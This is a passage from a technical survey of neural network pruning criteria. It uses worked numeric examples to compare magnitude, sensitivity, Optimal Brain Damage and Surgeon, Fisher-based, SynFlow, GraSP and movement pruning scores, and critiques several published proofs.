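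The expansion is reliable only for small steps. Laurent and colleagues point out that the error of the first-order estimate shrinks with the square of the step's length, and the error of the second-order estimate with its cube. But removal always moves a weight all the way to zero, and removing many small weights adds up to a long step. Setting 10,000 weights of 0.01 to zero moves the network as far as setting one weight of 1 to zero.

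Laurent and colleagues suggest limiting the error in these estimates by pruning in many rounds and recomputing the scores after each, so that every estimate covers a shorter step. They also suggest adding a penalty proportional to w² to each score, which discourages the removal of large weights. A strong enough penalty makes the ranking match the magnitude ranking.

### Two weights

The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is simple enough to check by hand. It is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. Its slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, and every entry of its Hessian is 1. At the point (1.5, 1), the loss is 0.125 and both slopes are 0.5.

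| Removed | First-order estimate | With curvature, without the cross term | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.75 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| w₂ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −1.25 | +0.375 | +1.875 |

The weights add up to 2.5 and the loss is lowest when they add up to 2, so shrinking either one a little lowers the loss. The first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate until the weight reaches zero, but the loss starts to rise once the sum drops below 2. The estimate therefore predicts a large drop in the loss from removing w₁, when the removal actually raises it. Adding the curvature term makes the estimate exact for removing either weight alone, because this loss has no higher-order terms. For removing both, the estimate is still wrong by the cross term, 1 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5.

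At the minimum (1, 1), the slopes are zero, so both sensitivity scores are zero. Yet removing either weight raises the loss by 0.5, and removing both raises it by 2. The Optimal Brain Damage scores are 0.5 each, which is correct for removing either weight alone, but they add up to only 1 for the pair.

For the loss ½(w₁ − w₂)², also at (1, 1), removing either weight alone again raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the difference between the weights stays at zero. Each weight has the same value, slope and curvature as in the previous example, and only the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian differs (−1 instead of +1). A score that uses only each weight's own value, slope and curvature therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although removing both weights raises the loss by 2 in the previous example and by 0 in this one.

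The small layer with inputs *a* and *b* has the same problem. Each weight's curvature score equals the increase in loss from removing that weight alone, so ranking by these scores also selects w₁ and w₂ for removal, although removing w₃ and w₄ would increase the loss less. The scores omit the cross terms, which are +2 for the pair w₁ and w₂ and −12 for the pair w₃ and w₄.

### Optimal Brain Damage and its assumptions

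Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), derived the score ½hw² from three assumptions. The "diagonal" approximation drops the cross terms, so the change in loss from removing several weights is the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. The "extremal" approximation assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are zero and no weight has negative curvature. The "quadratic" approximation drops all terms above second order.

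If h were the same for every weight, ½hw² would rank weights by their size, so magnitude pruning is the special case in which the loss curves equally in all directions. Hassibi and Stork observed this in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993).

Le Cun and colleagues tested their formula on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. They compared the sum of the scores with the measured rise in loss as they deleted more parameters. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to the growing number of cross terms and to higher-order terms, which matter more when larger weights are deleted.

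Their full procedure retrains the network after each round of deletions, which brings the slopes back towards zero before the next scoring. Many later methods prune in several rounds without retraining, so the network is no longer at a minimum after the first round. Even the starting network may not be at a minimum, since common training practices such as early stopping leave nonzero slopes. Laurent and colleagues therefore kept the first-order term and used |−g × w + ½hw²| as the score. This score is nearly the same as Optimal Brain Damage's when training has converged, and it remains valid when training has not converged.

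Away from a minimum, h can also be negative, and ½hw² then predicts that removing the weight lowers the loss, even if the slope indicates otherwise. Practical versions of Optimal Brain Damage avoid this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation, whose diagonal entries are never negative. This approximation keeps the curvature from how the loss depends on the network's outputs and drops the curvature from the outputs being nonlinear in the weights.

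### Keeping the cross terms

Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix and uses it in a different way. When it removes one weight, it also moves all the others to wherever the quadratic approximation puts the lowest loss. The score of weight q is

w_q² ÷ (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian.

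In the first two-weight example, the loss is flat along the line where w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the Hessian has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. With a constant of 0.0001 and weights (1, 1), the score of w₁ is about 0.0001, compared with 0.5 under Optimal Brain Damage. Their method also changes w₂ from 1 to 1.9999 to compensate for removing w₁.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different kinds of importance. Optimal Brain Damage estimates the increase in loss from removing w₁ while everything else stays fixed, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the increase after the other weights have adjusted, which is closer to what matters when the network is retrained afterward.

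Hassibi and Stork illustrated the difference with a nine-weight network trained on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining did not restore this ability in the other two. From some other starting points, the simpler methods also picked a suitable weight. The result shows that removing the wrong weight can do permanent damage, but because the network had almost no spare capacity, it doesn't show how often this happens in a large network. Optimal Brain Surgeon is also hard to scale up, because the inverse Hessian it uses is as large as the Hessian.

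### Squared gradients at a minimum

At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually aren't. Suppose a model has one weight w and outputs w for every input. Half the correct answers are 1 − s and half are 1 + s, and the loss on each example is half the squared error. For any value of s, the average loss is lowest at w = 1, its curvature there is 1, and removing the weight raises it by 0.5.

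The gradients on the two kinds of example are s and −s. Their average is zero, so the ordinary sensitivity score is zero. The average of their squares is s², so squared gradients stay above zero at convergence as long as the gradients differ between examples. If s is zero and the model fits every example perfectly, the squared gradients are also zero, even though removing the weight still raises the loss by 0.5. An over-parameterised network can come close to fitting all its training examples, and squared gradients on those examples then become a poor guide to how much removing a weight raises the loss.

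Averages of squared gradients are often justified as estimates of the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a change in a weight. To estimate it for one weight:

1. For each input, draw a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient as if that label were correct.
3. Square the gradient, and average over inputs and draws.

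Half the squared error is the loss of a model whose labels scatter around the prediction with a variance of 1. In the one-weight example, a label drawn from this model is therefore 1 plus noise of variance 1. The gradient is minus the noise, so its average square is 1, which equals the curvature for every value of s.

For networks that output probabilities, the Fisher information matches the Gauss-Newton curvature. Laurent and colleagues point out that when Optimal Brain Damage uses this curvature and omits the gradient term, its score estimates how far pruning moves the network's predicted probabilities from their original values, regardless of the correct labels. A removal that fixes the network's mistakes would therefore count as damage.

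The *empirical* Fisher replaces the labels drawn from the model with the real ones. This takes less computation, because calculating the true Fisher exactly for a classifier needs a separate gradient for every possible class. In the one-weight example, the empirical Fisher is s² instead of 1, so it equals the curvature only if the real answers vary as much as the model predicts. With s = 0.1, it is a hundred times too small. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it does not generally capture second-order information, and that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice.

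Molchanov and colleagues derived their score, (g × w)², as the square of the first-order change in loss. Averaged over examples while the weight stays fixed, it becomes w² times the average squared gradient. That is twice the Optimal Brain Damage score with the empirical Fisher in place of the curvature, so the two scores rank weights identically. Molchanov and colleagues noted a version of this link, interpreting their score at convergence as the variance of the gradient and as the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The link explains why a score built from first derivatives can still work at a minimum, but it also means that the score has the weaknesses of the empirical Fisher.

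GradPruner's average has no factor of w², so even with true gradients it would not be an estimate of the removal cost.

### Squaring a batch is not squaring each example

Training software normally returns one gradient per batch, averaged over the examples. Squaring that average is different from averaging the squared gradients of individual examples, because gradients with opposite signs cancel in the average.

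The general relation follows from a calculation in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020). Let ḡ be a weight's gradient averaged over all the data, and V the variance of its gradient from one example to the next. Then

- the average squared gradient of single examples is ḡ² + V, and
- the average squared gradient of random batches of b examples is ḡ² + V/b.

Batching doesn't change the part of the score that comes from the mean gradient ḡ, but it divides the part that comes from the variance between examples, V, by the batch size b. This can reverse the ranking of two weights, for example when weight A has ḡ = 0.1 and V = 0.01 and weight B has ḡ = 0 and V = 0.25.

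| Weight | Average square, single examples | Average square, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

B scores 12.5 times as high as A on single examples, but only a quarter as high on batches. At convergence ḡ is zero for every weight, so batching divides all the scores by b and doesn't change the ranking. Early in training, when GradPruner collects its gradients, ḡ can be large, and the batch size then affects which weights score highly.

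Drawing labels from the network's own predictions removes this problem. The expected gradient is then zero on every input, whether or not training has converged, so only the V term remains. Multiplying by the batch size therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information, which it does not do with real labels.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that two popular libraries square the batch gradient when they estimate the Fisher information, which they use to protect important weights while a network learns new tasks. Van de Ven trained a network on five successive image tasks and compared several versions of the estimate. Average final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with squared gradients from batches of 128, and 69.5% without protection. However, van de Ven tuned the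 strength of the protection separately for each version. On an easier benchmark, the best strength was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one.

The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of squared batch gradients. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used this average in place of the empirical Fisher in six settings, including merging several models into one. It performed about as well as the empirical Fisher and better than baselines that used neither. These results, like van de Ven's, show that a crude estimate can be good enough for some purposes. The experiments didn't test whether either quantity predicts how much the loss changes after removal.

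Adam's running average also mixes gradients from old and new values of the weights. With the usual decay rate of 0.999 per step, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues give 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, but 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37, so earlier steps contribute about 37% of the average.

### Weight times gradient as a relative change

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) proves three theorems about the score −g × w, which movement pruning adds up over training.

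First, weight times gradient is an ordinary gradient measured in logarithmic coordinates. For a nonzero weight w, let u be the logarithm of its absolute value. Adding 0.01 to u makes the weight about 1% larger in magnitude, whatever its size. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to u is g × w, where g is the slope with respect to w.

In the second theorem, each weight w_i grows by a small fraction ε_i, and the loss changes by the sum of ε_i × g_i × w_i, plus an error that shrinks with the square of the fractions. The third theorem fixes the overall size of the fractions (the square root of the sum of their squares). The loss then rises fastest when each fraction is proportional to g_i × w_i, so weights with large scores contribute most to the rise.

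Removing a parameter changes it by −100%, which is not small. In logarithmic coordinates the change is infinite, because the logarithm of a number approaching zero falls without limit. The two-weight loss at (1.5, 1) shows how the estimate fails as the reduction in w₁ grows.

| Reduction in w₁ | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0075 | −0.0074 |
| 10% | −0.075 | −0.064 |
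| 50% | −0.375 | −0.094 |
| 100% | −0.75 | +0.375 |

Datta and colleagues nevertheless use the theorems to explain why performance collapses when they mask a few thousand high-scoring weights in a language model. The theorems can't support that explanation. The score is −g × w, the first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when a weight is removed, so removing the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss. Yet masking those weights also made performance collapse. The experiments may still show that the score finds fragile weights, but the reason must be curvature, cross terms or higher-order effects that the theorems leave out.

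### Layers with equal totals

Relative changes also lead to a result that affects every method that ranks weights from different layers together. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the unit's input) by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves the network's output, and therefore its loss, unchanged. By the rule for small relative changes, the sum of g × w over the incoming weights and bias must then equal the sum over the outgoing weights.

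Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved this as a conservation law in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. The law holds at any point in training and for any single number computed from the network's output, not only the loss. It requires activation functions that are proportional to their input on each side of zero, such as ReLU or a linear function. It applies to the signed products, but SNIP's absolute values do not obey it exactly.

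Applying the law to each unit in turn shows that, in a simple fully connected network without biases, the signed scores of every layer add up to the same number. This makes sense because deleting any whole layer makes the output zero, so the loss is the same whichever layer is deleted. With biases, the scores of a layer's weights add up to that number only if the sum also includes the scores of the biases in that layer and all later ones.

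Equal totals mean that a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. Suppose a network has three layers with 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000 weights, and the scores in each layer are positive and add up to 1. The average score is 0.001 in the small layers and 0.00001 in the large one. If scores vary little within each layer, pruning by a single ranking removes the large layer's weights first. At about 98% sparsity, only the 2,000 weights in the small layers remain. No signal can cross the empty layer, so the network can't be trained. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse.

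The low scores in the large layer may be correct for individual weights, because many others contribute to the same computation. The error comes from adding these scores to estimate the effect of removing the whole layer, when none of those others remain. The sum omits the cross terms, as it did with two weights.

SNIP's scores are not exactly conserved, but Tanaka and colleagues found the same inverse relation when they scored the image classifier VGG-19 before training. They also found it for GraSP, which scores weights by how removing them would affect the network's gradients. Both methods pruned the largest layers most heavily. Random pruning takes the same share of every layer, so it emptied the smallest layers first. Magnitude pruning of an untrained network removed the widest layers first, because standard initialisation gives them smaller weights.

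Batch normalisation breaks the conservation law. It rescales each unit's input across a batch to a standard mean and variance, so multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by the same positive factor changes nothing. The sum of g × w over those weights is therefore exactly zero. This is true of a filter however important it is, because shrinking the filter has no effect until its weights reach zero. In networks with batch normalisation, this is a second reason, besides shrinking gradients, for the poor scores that Molchanov and colleagues got by adding products before squaring. Tanaka and colleagues still found the inverse relation between layer size and average score when they added batch normalisation to VGG-19.

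SynFlow uses the conservation law to prevent collapse. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. It then scores each weight by its value times the gradient of that total. In a simple network, the score is the size of the weight times the combined strength of the paths into it, times the combined strength of the paths out of it. The calculation needs no training data and does not depend on the task, so a SynFlow score is not an estimate of the loss after removal.

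All the scores are positive or zero, and every layer has the same total. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds, recomputing the scores each time. To reach 99% sparsity, each round keeps about 95.5% of the remaining weights. As the large layer shrinks, fewer weights share its total, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers, and more of the pruning shifts to those layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that positive, conserved scores avoid collapse whenever it is avoidable, provided that each round removes less total score than one layer holds. Emptying a layer would require removing its entire total in one round, which this condition rules out.

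In tests on 12 combinations of image classifiers and datasets, SynFlow gave the best accuracy when fewer than about one weight in 32 remained. With milder pruning, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. SynFlow's guarantee covers how many weights each layer keeps, not whether those weights are the useful ones.

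## Theory: scores and the path of gradient descent

Removing a weight sets it to zero in one step, and a Taylor estimate can be badly wrong over that distance. Training moves the same weight in thousands of small steps, and the product of weight and gradient is accurate for a small step. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, used this to explain why scores designed for trained networks also work early in training, when the network still performs poorly.

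Their analysis assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with an infinitely small learning rate. Each weight w then changes at the rate −g, where g is its gradient. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 equal one unit of time.

### Sensitivity as the growth rate of a squared weight

If a weight w changes at the rate −g, the chain rule gives the rate of change of w² as −2 × w × g. Summing this over a group of weights, such as a filter, gives the rate of change of the group's squared norm (the sum of its squared weights). The absolute value of that rate is twice the group's sensitivity score. Sensitivity pruning therefore removes the groups whose squared norm is changing most slowly.

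Lubana and Dick describe these as the parameters with the least tendency to change, and conclude that removing them preserves the path of training. That description fits the norm but not the individual weights. A weight of 5 with a gradient of 0.01 and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 1 both score 0.05, although the second is changing 100 times as fast. The mismatch is greater with batch normalisation, which makes the signed sum of w × g over a filter's incoming weights exactly zero, so under gradient flow the filter's norm stays constant however quickly its individual weights change.

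All three networks in Lubana and Dick's experiments use batch normalisation. Their appendix describes the score they used as a variant of SNIP applied to a whole filter. If that variant sums absolute values, batch normalisation doesn't force the score to zero, but the score no longer equals the rate of change of the filter's norm.

### How far the weights travel

Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of all the squared gradients. For training that lasts a time T, Lubana and Dick derive the bound

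(distance moved)² ÷ T ≤ fall in loss,

where the distance is the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. If the weights move in a straight line at a constant speed s, they cover a distance sT while the loss falls by s²T, and the two sides are equal. A path that bends or changes speed covers less distance for the same fall in loss.

Weights usually start small, so the distance they move is close to their final size. Lubana and Dick scored filters by their norm and by their distance from the starting point, and the two scores had an average correlation of 0.994 over training. They infer that magnitude pruning removes the parameters that have contributed least to reducing the loss, and that the pruned network then trains faster.

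The bound doesn't support that inference because it relates the distance travelled by the whole parameter vector to the total fall in loss, without showing how much each weight contributed to that fall. The same derivation also shows that a single weight's squared distance divided by T is at most its squared gradient added up over time. A weight that has travelled far must therefore have had large gradients, but a weight that ended near its starting point may also have had them. For example, if the gradient is −1 for one unit of time and +1 for the next, the weight returns to where it began, but its accumulated squared gradient is 2.

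The bound also covers only training that has already happened. It can't show how fast a pruned network will learn from then on.

### Magnitude against sensitivity on three image classifiers

Lubana and Dick tested their predictions on VGG-13, MobileNet-V1 (a compact design with little redundancy) and ResNet-56. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each network started from random weights and went through 1, 5 or 25 rounds of pruning. In each round, it trained for one epoch (a pass through the data) and then lost some filters. Training then continued until every network had used the same total number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, pruning removed 60% to 75% of the filters, or roughly 88% to 94% of the parameters.

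Magnitude beat sensitivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and number of rounds. The gaps were small, from 0.04 to 1.43 percentage points, with a standard deviation below 0.3 across three seeds. The exception was VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 after one round, where sensitivity won by 0.7 points. One of the 17 wins is doubtful, because the main results and the appendix disagree about VGG-13 after 25 rounds. The main results give sensitivity an accuracy of 68.11%, below magnitude's 68.31%, but the appendix gives a loss of 0.51 points from 69.62%, which would put sensitivity ahead at 69.11%.

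The magnitude-pruned networks also converged faster, as predicted. But pruning by the two scores can remove different numbers of filters from each layer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those numbers from the effect of which filters are removed within a layer. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't test the mechanism.

Lubana and Dick also tried multiplying each weight's sensitivity by its magnitude, which favours removing small weights that barely affect the loss. This combined score beat plain sensitivity in all 18 combinations and usually beat magnitude after 25 rounds.

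### GraSP and the size of the gradient

Wang, Zhang and Grosse, who proposed GraSP in 2020, argued that an untrained network has no useful loss to preserve, so what matters is how quickly the pruned network can learn. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient, so GraSP removes the weights whose removal is expected to raise that norm. *Pruning for Sparse Diffusion Models based on Gradient Flow* (2025) applies the same aim to models that generate images and tightens the mask gradually.

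A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives a change of about −2 × w × (Hg) in the squared gradient norm when a weight w is removed, where Hg is the weight's entry in the product of the Hessian and the gradient. GraSP uses w × (Hg) as the score and removes the weights with the lowest scores first. Under gradient flow, the same product appears in the second time derivative of the squared weight norm, which is 2 × (g² + w × (Hg)) for a single weight with gradient g.

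Lubana and Dick object that a gradient can also grow because the network has become worse. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w = 1 and loss ½(w − 2)². The gradient g is −1 and the curvature H is 1, so w × (Hg) is −1 and GraSP ranks the weight for early removal. Removing it raises the squared gradient from 1 to 4, as intended, but only by raising the loss from 0.5 to 2. The first-order estimate of the change in loss, −w × g, correctly predicts that the loss will rise.

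They plotted w × (Hg) against w × g for filters at the start of training, after 40 epochs and after 160, and found the two highly correlated at all three points. Their written argument has a sign error. It pairs the most negative values of w × g with large positive values of w × (Hg), which GraSP would keep, but their conclusion requires the two to have the same sign, as they do in the single-weight example.

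The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 after five rounds of pruning, which removed 65% of the filters from VGG-13 and MobileNet and 50% from ResNet-56. The published version of GraSP divides the network's outputs by a "temperature" of 200 before computing the score, to reduce its bias toward removals that raise the loss. The last version in the table uses the absolute value of w × (Hg), which keeps the gradient norm steady instead of raising it.

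| Pruning score | VGG-13 | MobileNet | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 69.6% | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| Magnitude | 69.3% | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| Sensitivity | 67.9% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| GraSP, temperature 200 | 66.4% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| GraSP, temperature 1 | 54.6% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GraSP, absolute value | 68.1% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Random | 64.1% | 62.6% | 62.0% |

The result for random pruning on ResNet-56 is unfairly low because some of the network's layers have only 16 filters. In those layers, a small cut per round often rounds down to zero filters, which shifts the pruning to the later layers.

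More rounds made GraSP worse. After 25 rounds at temperature 1, ResNet-56 had 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is chance level, while the absolute-value version had 68.0%. The temperature made little difference after one round on networks close to their starting weights. The objection therefore applies mainly to networks that have trained for at least a few epochs, but GraSP was designed for untrained networks.

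The failure began in the first layers. The rate at which the loss falls is the sum of the layers' squared gradient norms. Early in training the first layers had the largest gradients, so GraSP without the high temperature pruned them most heavily, and the networks never recovered.

### Two sums over training

Adding up the rates along the whole path gives exact meanings for the movement score and for squared-gradient accumulation.

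The movement score adds up −w × g over training, and under gradient flow −g is the rate at which w changes. The sum is therefore half the growth in the weight's square:

movement score = ½ × (final w² − starting w²),

when the scores and the weights use the same learning rate. A weight that grows from 1.0 to 1.1 scores ½ × (1.21 − 1.00) = 0.105. A weight that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 scores ½ × (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.04. The second weight moved twice as far and tripled in size, yet movement pruning would remove it first. The path in between makes no difference.

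The final square of a weight therefore equals its starting square plus twice its movement score, so movement pruning ranks weights by the change in their squares. This ranking is nearly the same as magnitude pruning's for a network trained from near zero. The two rankings differ in a pre-trained model, where the starting values largely determine the final magnitudes.

Squared gradients add up to something else. The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of all the squared gradients, so over a whole run

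fall in loss = the sum, over all weights, of each weight's accumulated g².

Each weight's accumulated squared gradient is its share of the fall in loss. Averaging the squared gradients over steps instead of adding them up divides every weight's share by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

### What real training changes

Real training takes finite steps. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, one step changes w² by −2ηwg + η²g², so over many steps the movement score falls short of half the growth in w² by ½η² times the sum of squared gradients. Suppose a weight of 1.0 has a gradient of +1 and then −1, at a learning rate of 0.1. It moves to 0.9 and back to 1.0, but its score changes by −0.1 and then +0.09, a net change of −0.01. Eleven such round trips lower the score by 0.11, which is more than the 0.105 the score gains when a weight grows from 1.0 to 1.1.

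Lubana and Dick extend their results to training on random batches by averaging over the batches and dropping the η² term. This is reasonable for one small step, which is all their sensitivity result requires. But a movement score sums over thousands of steps, and the dropped term always has the same sign, so the error accumulates.

Large steps also make credit inaccurate. For the loss ½hw², a step with learning rate 1/h lands on the minimum. The loss falls by ½hw², but the credit, which is the learning rate times the squared gradient, is hw², twice as much. At a learning rate of 2/h, the weight jumps back and forth between w and −w, and its credit keeps rising while the loss stays the same. Noise from random batches inflates the credit further.

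In movement pruning, a weight's score stops tracking its growth once the weight is masked, because the weight is frozen while its score keeps changing. If the weight is frozen at 0.5 and the gradient it would have had is −0.2, ten steps at a score learning rate of 0.1 add 0.1 to the score.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, adds −λw to the rate at which w changes, where λ sets its strength. A weight stops changing when the loss gradient g balances the decay, at g = −λw. Its movement score still rises at the rate λw² if the score uses only the gradient of the task loss. With λ = 0.01, a weight resting at 1.0 adds 0.105 to its score in 10.5 units of time, as much as a weight that grows from 1.0 to 1.1 without decay. The sensitivity score of a resting weight is also λw², so it ranks resting weights in the same order as magnitude does.

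Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so two weights can move at the same speed even though one has gradients ten times as large. For the same growth, the weight with the larger gradients gets a movement score ten times as high. It also reduces the loss about ten times as much per step, but its accumulated squared gradient is 100 times as large, so squared gradients overstate its relative contribution to reducing the loss tenfold. Huang and colleagues train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the identity for squared gradients would not hold for GradPruner even if it used the true gradients.

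### Credit for learning is not removal cost

Even under perfect gradient flow, a weight's credit for reducing the loss during training is a different quantity from the increase in loss caused by removing it. For example, suppose a model has four weights that don't interact, and its loss is half the sum of their squared distances from their best values of 3, 1, 1 and 0. Each weight trains until it reaches its best value.

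| Weight | Start | End | Movement score | Share of fall in loss | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Grows | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Shrinks | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shrinks to zero | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weight that stays put started at its best value, so its gradient, credit and movement score are all zero. Yet removing it raises the loss nine times as much as removing either of the weights that end at 1. The weight that shrinks to zero is tied for the highest credit, but removing it doesn't change the loss. Keeping the two weights with the most credit would keep the two that shrank and raise the loss by 5. Movement pruning keeps the right pair here, but only because the other two weights shrank. Any weight that grew even slightly would rank above the most important one.

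This situation is typical of fine-tuning, where the model starts with weights that already do much of what the new task requires. A score that measures learning will rate those weights low because they need no further training.

*Hyperflux* (2025) raises the same problem for first-order scores near convergence. It removes weights during training and measures their gradients at zero, where an important weight's gradient is large. In the table, the weight that stays put has a gradient of 0 at its final value of 3 and −3 at zero. The drawback is that the network has to run without the weight, and the result depends on which other weights are missing at the time.

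### Other ways of assigning credit

Researchers who study how networks learn several tasks in turn developed similar sums to protect what a network has already learned. Synaptic intelligence, from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), estimates each weight's contribution to the fall in loss by multiplying its gradient by its actual update at every step and adding up the products. When the next task begins, a penalty discourages changes to the weights that contributed most. As *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out, if each update follows the gradient, this contribution can be computed by adding up the weight's own squared updates. Because synaptic intelligence uses the actual update, its estimate is also correct to first order under Adam, unlike a sum of squared gradients.

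Synaptic intelligence then divides each contribution by the squared distance the weight moved, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. For the three weights in the table that moved, this gives 0.125 ÷ 0.25, 0.5 ÷ 1 and 0.5 ÷ 1, all equal to 0.5, which is half the curvature of the loss. Multiplying by the square of the final weight gives the Optimal Brain Damage score, which for all three equals the true increase in loss from removing the weight. The weight that never moved still gets zero, because the method can't estimate the curvature without movement.

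The method seems to measure something other than credit. It uses the same batch to choose the update and to estimate the gradient, so the batch's noise is multiplied by itself and does not average out. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* separated the credit from the noise by computing the gradient from an independent batch. On a sequence of image tasks, the original method reached an average accuracy of 74.4%, a version without the noise bias reached 72.5%, and a version that used only the noise reached 75.1%. The paper's explanation is that the accumulated noise approximates the square root of the Fisher information. Larger batches contain less noise, and with batches of 2,048 the original method's accuracy fell to 70.0%. A squared-gradient score collected from batches also includes squared noise, so its success wouldn't show that credit is a good measure of importance.

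Loss change allocation is a more exact way to divide the change in loss among the parameters. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computes each parameter's share with a Runge-Kutta integrator, which evaluates the gradient at several points within each step. The shares add up to the whole change, and the sign of each share shows whether that parameter's movement raised or lowered the loss. Some entire layers raised the loss overall. Lan and colleagues suggest that these layers oscillate and lag behind the rest of the network.

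Squared gradients are never negative, so they can't be used to identify a layer whose share is negative. A negative share wouldn't mean the layer can be removed, either. In a network without skip connections, deleting any layer cuts off the signal, whether or not its recent updates helped.

Later work sometimes describes a score in terms of the training path but computes it without following that path. *Alternating Gradient Flow Utility* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an integral along training that multiplies the gradient at a channel's output by the rate at which that output changes. It then replaces the small change in the output with the whole output, which gives the absolute value of output times gradient, averaged over batches. The algorithm doesn't update the weights between those batches, so the result is a sensitivity score at one fixed point, close to the score that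 Molchanov and colleagues used in 2016. The theory of gradient flow therefore does not justify it.

### Does swapping connections lower the loss?

Sanh and colleagues state that movement pruning, as an optimisation problem, will converge, and offer a proof in an appendix. The proof adapts an earlier one for networks whose weights never change. It considers a layer that keeps only one connection and asks what happens when another connection overtakes it in score and replaces it:

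1. For the newcomer to overtake, its score must have risen by at least as much as the old connection's score in that step.
2. Each score rises by the learning rate times −(gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's input) × (signal the connection carries).
3. A first-order expansion predicts that the swap changes the loss by the newcomer's gradient times its signal, minus the same product for the old connection.
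4. By the inequality in step 1, that predicted change is zero or negative, so the loss falls.

Step 3 is the weak point. Sanh and colleagues justify the expansion by saying that the learning rate for the weights is small, so the unit's input changes little. But the swap deletes one whole signal and inserts another, and the learning rate doesn't affect the size of that change.

A single unit can show the failure. Its input should be 1.1, and the loss is half the squared error. Connection 1 is in use and supplies a signal of 1, so the loss is 0.005. Connection 2 is masked and would supply a signal of 5. The input is 0.1 too small, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.1. At a score learning rate of 0.1, connection 1's score rises by 0.01 per step and connection 2's by 0.05. If connection 1's score starts 0.1 higher, connection 2's score overtakes it after three steps.

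According to the proof, the swap should lower the loss by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, but the loss is only 0.005 and can't go below zero. Instead, the input jumps to 5 and the loss rises to about 7.6. One step later, the gradient has changed sign and connection 1 returns. With a weight learning rate of 0.001, the faulty swap happens again about 40 steps after that.

The argument is more reasonable for a large layer, where each unit adds up hundreds of signals and one swap changes the total only slightly. It requires the swapped signals, not the learning rate, to be small. Sanh and colleagues extend the proof to many simultaneous swaps, but small changes can add up to a large one, and the expansion leaves out the interactions between them. A gradient from one batch also does not guarantee a lower loss on the rest of the data. Even if the loss fell at each swap, that would not prove that the mask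 eventually stops changing.

*Learning Compatible Multi-Prize Subnetworks for Asymmetric Retrieval* (2025) uses nearly the same argument as a convergence proof for its own learned scores. Its swapped connections feed the same unit, as in the example above, so the example applies directly.

Sanh and colleagues also claim that their guarantee fails if pruning ranks weights by the absolute value of the accumulated score. Their proof considers a rule that keeps only weights whose scores lie below a negative threshold. When every score is negative, the absolute-value rule keeps the same weights. A connection then enters the network because its score has fallen furthest, and to first order the loss should rise. This part of the argument is sound to first order, and one such case refutes a general guarantee.

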